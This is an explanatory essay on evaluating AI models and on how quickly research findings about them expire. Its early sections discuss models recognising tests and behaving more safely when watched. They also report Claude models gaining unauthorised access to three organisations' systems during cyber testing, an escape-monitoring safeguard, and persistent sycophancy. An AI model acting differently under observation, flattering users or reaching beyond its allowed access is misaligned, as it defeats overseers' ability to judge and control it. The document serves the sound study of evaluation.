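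Apollo concluded that its tests could provide little evidence about the model's alignment without substantial, time-consuming further experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. In a joint statement, Apollo and Anthropic ask readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

When a model often recognises a test, few runs may be left to judge it by. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 200 runs, but its output mentions the test in 190 of them. If those 190 can't be trusted, only ten are left. A model that misbehaves in 26% of unrecognised runs would still behave well in all ten about one time in 20. The model may also have recognised the test in some of those ten without mentioning it.

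Bad behaviour in the other 190 runs would have been worth investigating, but it wouldn't have been conclusive either. A model that thinks a situation is fictional may do things it wouldn't do to real people, as the forged transcripts suggest. Apollo was therefore reasonable to draw no conclusion, though this left Anthropic without a verdict from one of the few outside groups that specialise in this work.

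AISI tested the same model, Opus 4.6, for three working days and got very different results. The model rarely mentioned being evaluated, and AISI found no case of it sabotaging safety research. How often a model mentions testing evidently depends on the test as well as the model. But when AISI showed Opus 4.6 a simulated conversation and a real one, the model identified the simulation 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. AISI warned that the model might behave differently if it had a real opportunity for sabotage.

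In its risk report, as quoted on the news site of the Indian brokerage Upstox, Anthropic described a "moderate effect" in which the model generally acted more safely when it suspected a test. Anthropic didn't think this was hiding important problems, because it had improved its tests, studied the model's internal workings and watched the model in real pilot use. Those are sensible reasons, since the three kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. But a moderate average effect doesn't rule out a large one in the rare situations that matter most for safety.

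### Making tests resemble real use

The obvious response is to make tests harder to recognise, but it isn't always clear which details to improve. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined open-weight models in simulated workplace dilemmas and found that their awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario around it was. This fits AISI's view that the task is harder to disguise than the files and tools around it.

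The same paper reports a much easier way to reduce test awareness. Some system prompts encourage a model to reflect on its own situation, and removing those instructions eliminated the awareness even in capable models. Evaluators who include such instructions to get more informative reasoning may be causing part of the problem.

Evaluators can also build tests from conversations that real people have had. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment (2026)* describes a method for doing this:

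1. Take conversations with an earlier model and remove details that identify the users.
2. Keep the beginning of each conversation unchanged.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Count how often the new responses contain each kind of bad behaviour.

The researchers compared these counts with the new model's behaviour after release and found them informative. They also found that evaluation awareness was much closer to its real-use rate in the simulated conversations than in traditional tests. The method reduces the error in the earlier formula by making p and q similar. If a model suspects a test in 10% of the simulated conversations and 8% of the real ones, and a and b are still 1% and 5%, the error is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

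The researchers showed that public collections of chats also give informative forecasts, so academics and other outsiders don't necessarily need a company's private records to use the method.

The method relies on what people asked an older model, and a more capable one may attract new kinds of request. The new model writes only the next response, so the test can't show how a conversation would have developed from there. Evaluators also need many conversations to find rare behaviour, about 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of something that happens once in 100,000. Invented dilemmas are still useful because they can create a rare situation on demand, even though models recognise them more easily as tests.

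### Suppressing awareness and watching real use

Evaluators can also rerun a test while suppressing the model's internal signal that it is being tested, and see whether it behaves worse. Anthropic has done this with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The method can expose a problem that good behaviour in an ordinary test would hide.

A bad result under steering is harder to interpret. If about half of the fall in refusals comes from direct interference with refusal, as Feng and colleagues estimated for QwQ-32B, the steered model will look more dangerous than the original. Evaluators can reduce this error by preserving the refusal signal, and they can suppress random neurons for comparison. Neither step guarantees that the steered model behaves as the original would if it believed the situation was real. Also, outsiders can rarely steer a commercial model.

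Evaluators can observe a model in actual use instead of imitating that use. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic collected reports from its own staff during a pilot and analysed data from outside customers who had agreed to take part. This evidence includes requests that no evaluator would have thought of, and the model suspects it is being tested only as often as it does in ordinary use.

A model observed in deployment can do real harm before anybody notices. A small pilot limits the possible damage but will probably miss rare problems, while a larger one finds more of them but is closer to a release. Observation works best for common, mild faults and worst for a rare act that a model carries out only when the stakes are high.

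### When a realistic test reaches real systems

The most convincing test environment is a real one, such as the live internet, but a model tested there can affect people who never agreed to take part. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude models reached the internet during tests that involved an outside company's environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet.

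Anthropic then added a safeguard, which it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A separate program monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests, a problem that went beyond accidental connections. The company suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

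Testing a model without internet access protects outsiders but makes some tests less realistic. Evaluators can give the model stored copies of websites, but searches for anything they haven't copied will fail, and forms and accounts may not work as they do online. A capable model could take these gaps as signs of a test. Evaluators can have fewer gaps if they copy more sites, which costs more, or choose tasks that people normally do offline.

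Live access is also risky if the model mistakes its real environment for a simulation. Abdelnabi and Salem's results suggest that some models are more willing to do harm when they treat a task as an exercise. A model that has learned to expect artificial tests could therefore act less carefully on a real website than an ordinary user's assistant would, and harm the people who run the site.

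## Whether lasting expertise about AI can be built

By the time evaluators have learned how one model behaves in tests and in real use, its developer may have replaced it. Finlayson told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life". A sceptic could say the same about the knowledge of the people who do the research:

1. People become experts through repeated experience, with clear feedback, in a stable setting.
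2. AI systems change before people get enough feedback about them.
3. What experts know about AI therefore expires before it becomes reliable.

If this argument is right, someone who has studied AI for ten years will judge the next model little better than a newcomer.

### What expertise needs

The idea that expertise needs stability and feedback has good support in psychology. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein asked when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition fails, and Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose intuition often works. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions. The signs people can observe must have a stable relationship to what happens next, and people need long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback.

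Nurses in intensive care units for newborns could spot dangerous infections before blood tests did. But experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, even after years of experience.

The sceptic applies these findings too broadly in two ways. First, Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, meaning judgments that come to mind without deliberate analysis. AI evaluators do rely on intuition, as Anthropic's 16 staff probably did when they judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher. But counting how many tasks a model completed or calculating a margin of error doesn't require intuition.

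A setting can also be stable when the things in it change. A fire commander never sees the same fire twice, but the signs that a building is about to collapse stay much the same. So a new model every two months rules out expertise only if the signs people learned from older models no longer mean the same thing in newer ones. But Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found experts perform better when the things they judge don't change, so frequent releases probably make learning harder.

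### How rarely researchers check their conclusions

Iacono audited 40 studies that appeared between 18 July 2025 and 17 July 2026. At publication, the newest model named in each study was a median of 281 days old, or about four main releases at OpenAI's recent pace. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. Faster publishing wouldn't always have helped. One paper appeared three days after acceptance, but its newest model was already about 287 days old. In three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models tested were 455 to 722 days old.

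For 35 of the 40 studies, a newer version of at least one tested model was already available. Only three studies had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor. A fourth added a newer model late but did not present it as an update.

The lack of retests matters more for expertise than the age of the models, because a researcher who never repeats a test on a newer model gets no feedback on which conclusions last. Retests are lacking partly because of habit and money, which researchers and funders could change, and partly for reasons beyond their control. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) examined 69 studies that used OpenAI's services and found only five fit for reproduction.

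Iacono's figures describe only the 40 studies he selected. He chose them by hand to cover a wide range of subjects, found candidates with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and had no second person check his coding. All 40 studies included an OpenAI model. The larger audits confirm that research lags behind the newest models, but they didn't measure how often researchers retest.

### Claims that expire at different speeds

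Iacono argues that people should ask whether a particular claim is out of date, not whether a whole paper is. He calls this claim currency, meaning how far a conclusion is still supported after the tested system has changed. He sorts claims into four types:

| Type of claim | Examples | How soon it may expire | What researchers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current ability or ranking | Pass rates, leaderboard positions | Soon after a major release or a change of harness | Date the claim and retest if the conclusion could change |
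| Behaviour of a product | Refusals, speed, cost | When the product or its rules change | Report the full set-up and decide what would prompt a review |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | Kinds of failure, effects of prompts | Varies, and a pattern can outlast a score | Retest typical failures |
| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, ways of working | Often more slowly | Check whether the effect depends on what the model can do |

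One study can contain several types of claim. The Oxford medical trial reported how often the models named a relevant condition, which is a claim about the models' ability, and how often people overlooked a correct suggestion, which is a claim about people.

Nobody has tested whether reviewers would sort claims into the four proposed types the same way, or whether the types predict which findings last. METR's developer trials are a reason for caution. They measured an effect on people's work, yet the estimate went from a slowdown to a probable speed-up within about a year.

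### Prompting advice that went out of date

In 2022, researchers found that language models solved more maths problems if the prompt included worked examples or the phrase "Let's think step by step". Both became standard advice. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested them on three small models from 2024, using school maths problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with the best result for any number of worked examples taken from the problem set:

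| Model | Problem alone | With worked examples | With "step by step" phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (general) | 67.3% | 80.3% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (general, stronger at reasoning) | 88.6% | 87.6% | 90.9% |
| Mathstral 7B (trained for maths) | 83.8% | 74.2% | 86.1% |

Worked examples raised Llama's score by 13 points and lowered Mathstral's by almost 10. Pushkin and colleagues think Mathstral already reasoned in steps, so the examples only interfered by imposing a different style. The phrase still raised all three models' scores, by 14 points for Llama and about two for each of the others.

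These models came out within a few months of each other, so the comparison shows the effect of different training, not of time. But developers have since trained many of their main models to reason before answering, and have changed their advice accordingly. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* tells customers that asking such models to think step by step is unnecessary and can make results worse. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends starting again with the shortest prompt that works, because old prompts often spell out steps that only earlier models needed.

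*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models on 195 Python tasks. Adding two examples to the prompt raised the number of tasks GPT-3.5 Turbo solved from about 82 to 90, but raised GPT-4o's only from about 83 to 85. In the Qwen family, by contrast, the examples helped only the newer model, which solved about two more tasks, while the older one solved four fewer. Showing the models wrong explanations alongside right ones helped both GPT models solve about seven or eight more tasks.

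The differences are small, and Rudyk and colleagues didn't test whether they could be due to chance. With plain prompts, GPT-4o solved 42.3% of the tasks in their study, compared with 47.7% in the study they were partly repeating. That gap is larger than any of the prompting gains above. The results are better evidence that prompting advice needs checking on each new model than that it expires predictably.

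### Flattery as a lasting finding

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares models by release date and reports that every model gave more considerations for the user's position than against it. The average has risen slightly since 2024, but the rise could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136).

The amount of sycophancy is less stable. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average scores for three generations of Google's Gemini models, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy. The average rose from 1.43 in Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in Gemini 3.0. Each average has a margin of error of about 0.04, so the rise and fall were real, though modest.

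The prompting advice became outdated because it made up for a weakness, the failure to reason in steps, that showed up in benchmark scores and that developers worked hard to remove. The sycophancy finding has lasted because the main cause of sycophancy is probably still there. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. It is therefore useful to ask what causes any finding and whether anybody is removing that cause. Developers are also trying to reduce sycophancy, so this finding may become outdated too.

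The sycophancy finding also lasted partly because it is less specific. "All models flatter their users" is true however much they flatter, while Gemini's score of 1.43 was out of date one generation later. In Facchini's repeated audit of start-up investments, the bias towards elite universities similarly persisted but changed in size. Experts who know the direction of an effect know what to test for, but they still have to measure its size in each new model.

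### Expertise in mechanisms, methods and institutions

One reply to the sceptic is that experts can learn why models behave as they do, not just how one model behaves. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example. Because language models learn by predicting the next token, researchers expected them to be more accurate when the right answer is a likely sequence of words, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. When GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher, it was right 51% of the time if the answer was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely series of words. Those scores describe an older model, but researchers can still use the reasoning to decide where to look for errors in newer ones. The effect may be weaker in models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning, since their training rewards more than predicting text.

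Research on persuasion shows both the value and the limits of knowing a mechanism. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people argue for policies in online chats. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and the people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. On a 100-point scale, AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After the debaters had trained against the AI, it still led by 4.1 points, but the lead disappeared when the AI had to keep its messages as short as theirs and write them as slowly.

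Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI persuades better because it supplies more information faster. If so, future models should have the same advantage. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the limit also made the AI's messages shorter, and length itself might affect persuasion. The debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation after training but weren't significantly more persuasive.

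People may correctly understand what makes AI models persuasive and still not know how to use a particular model. An earlier study found that instructing models to argue with information made them more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to four newer models. It made little difference to most of them, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect on people's support for a policy from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7.

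Expertise can also lie in methods. Influenza viruses change constantly, and twice a year the World Health Organization recommends which strains the next vaccines should contain, once for each hemisphere. Each time, researchers update the strains but keep the same network for collecting samples, the same laboratory tests and much the same way of making vaccines. The results still vary. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the vaccine's effectiveness ranged from 19% to 60% across the seasons from 2010–11 to 2019–20.

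Several AI evaluation methods can carry over from model to model. A permutation test can detect a change in any model that returns probabilities, and randomly varying one clue that a model is being tested can show whether any given model reacts to it. Institutions can keep these methods, along with old results and access agreements, when staff leave. AISI's staff, for example, can compare a new model with the many earlier ones they have tested.

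### Where the comparison with influenza breaks down

The sceptic can answer that AI may change in kind, so that old explanations no longer apply. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) looks at where AI agents fail during long security tasks. Gemini 2.5 mostly failed before it had observed the state of the system it was working on. Gemini 3.7 usually completed that step but often failed later. Someone who had learned to fix Gemini 2.5's early failures would have been working on the wrong part of the task for Gemini 3.7.

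The method did carry over. The researchers divided the task into checkpoints to see where a model stopped, then removed a suspected obstacle to see whether that helped. This showed that the old explanation no longer fit. But some methods become outdated too. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) cites research showing that AI judges trained on the answers of today's models grade later models' answers less well.

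Influenza also sometimes changes in kind. The 2009 pandemic strain was so different from earlier ones that the seasonal vaccine gave little protection. A more important difference between influenza and AI is that AI systems can respond to being studied. Influenza viruses evolve to escape people's immunity, but nobody designs them to do well in laboratory tests. AI developers train models to do well on tests, and some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

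Experience can mislead when checking a prediction changes the outcome. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them. His predictions kept coming true, which gave him reason to trust his intuition.

An AI evaluator could make a similar mistake. Suppose a model behaves well in every test because it recognises the tests. Each result makes the evaluator more confident but no better at predicting what the model will do in real use. Reports from real use could correct the mistake, but more tests of the same kind won't.

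The sceptic's argument therefore holds for only some kinds of knowledge. Kahneman and Klein call skill at some of a profession's tasks but not others "fractionated expertise", and they think it is normal. Auditors, for instance, can be good at checking unpaid bills and much worse at noticing fraud. AI experts can probably become good at designing fair comparisons and knowing which failures to look for. They are less likely to become good at predicting the next model's scores, or how it will behave when it treats the stakes as real.

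### Keeping shared knowledge up to date

The easiest way to keep a claim from misleading people is to date it. Iacono also wants researchers to add a one-paragraph note when a journal accepts their paper, listing the models released since their tests and the conclusions those models might affect. This requires no new experiments.

Researchers can also plan retests. Iacono suggests choosing a small set of important cases in advance, such as difficult or safety-critical ones, and running them again after a major release, when the provider withdraws the tested model, or on a set date. The original results stay unchanged, and the new ones appear as a dated supplement.

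Some researchers already repeat studies when AI models change or are about to be withdrawn. Chen, Kalla and Le ran their first experiment in August 2025 and found the four chatbots they tested more persuasive than campaign adverts, whereas an earlier study of an older model had found no significant difference. When stronger models came out that autumn, they ran a second experiment in November. They left out the adverts because the older chatbots had already beaten them, which saved money. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) repeats a study of how well AI finds flaws in blockchain programs, because OpenAI was about to shut down the three model snapshots that study relied on.

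A small retest can settle some questions but not others. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) examines whether different models extract the same measurements from the same company calls. Rescoring every call after each model release would have been impractical, so the researchers tested newer models on a random sample of 250. The newer models followed a simple counting rule more accurately, but their scores for evasive language still barely correlated with a traditional measure (0.06 and 0.11). With 250 calls, the margin of error is about 0.12 either way, so the retest could rule out strong agreement with the traditional measure but not a slight improvement.

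Retests can also miss the problem they are meant to check. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) tests whether failures that users don't notice are specific to older models. The researchers gave real users' questions to four later models and found a similar mix of failures in each. But they could test only single replies, because they couldn't know how users would have responded to the new answers, and several of the failures hardly ever occur in a single reply.

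Living reviews apply the same idea to a whole body of research. Researchers doing an ordinary review collect and summarise the studies on a question once, but in a living review they keep searching and revise the summary when new results come in. The World Health Organization kept its drug advice up to date this way during the COVID-19 pandemic. It advised against remdesivir in November 2020, then recommended it in April 2022 for patients with mild illness who were at high risk of going to hospital.

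That example shows that experts can revise shared advice quickly when good new trials appear. A living review of AI would be harder, because it can't be more current than the studies it covers. If those studies tested models that were already 395 days old, monthly updates would do little to bring the review closer to the frontier. The reviewers would also have to decide which old results still apply to new models. Reviewers of a drug don't have this problem, because the drug's formula is fixed.

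The International AI Safety Report, a government-backed assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has come out on a faster schedule. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The writers judged that AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report, so they published two shorter updates in between, one in October 2025 on new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and one in November on safeguards and risk management.

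The updates show that a large international group can report on AI more than once a year, but there is little evidence on whether the updates improve the decisions of the officials who read them. Iacono's recommendations are equally untested. He asks whether small retests lead to the same conclusion as full ones, which researchers could find out with fairly few resources. Any team that repeats a whole study on a new model could check whether a subset chosen in advance would have led to the same conclusion.
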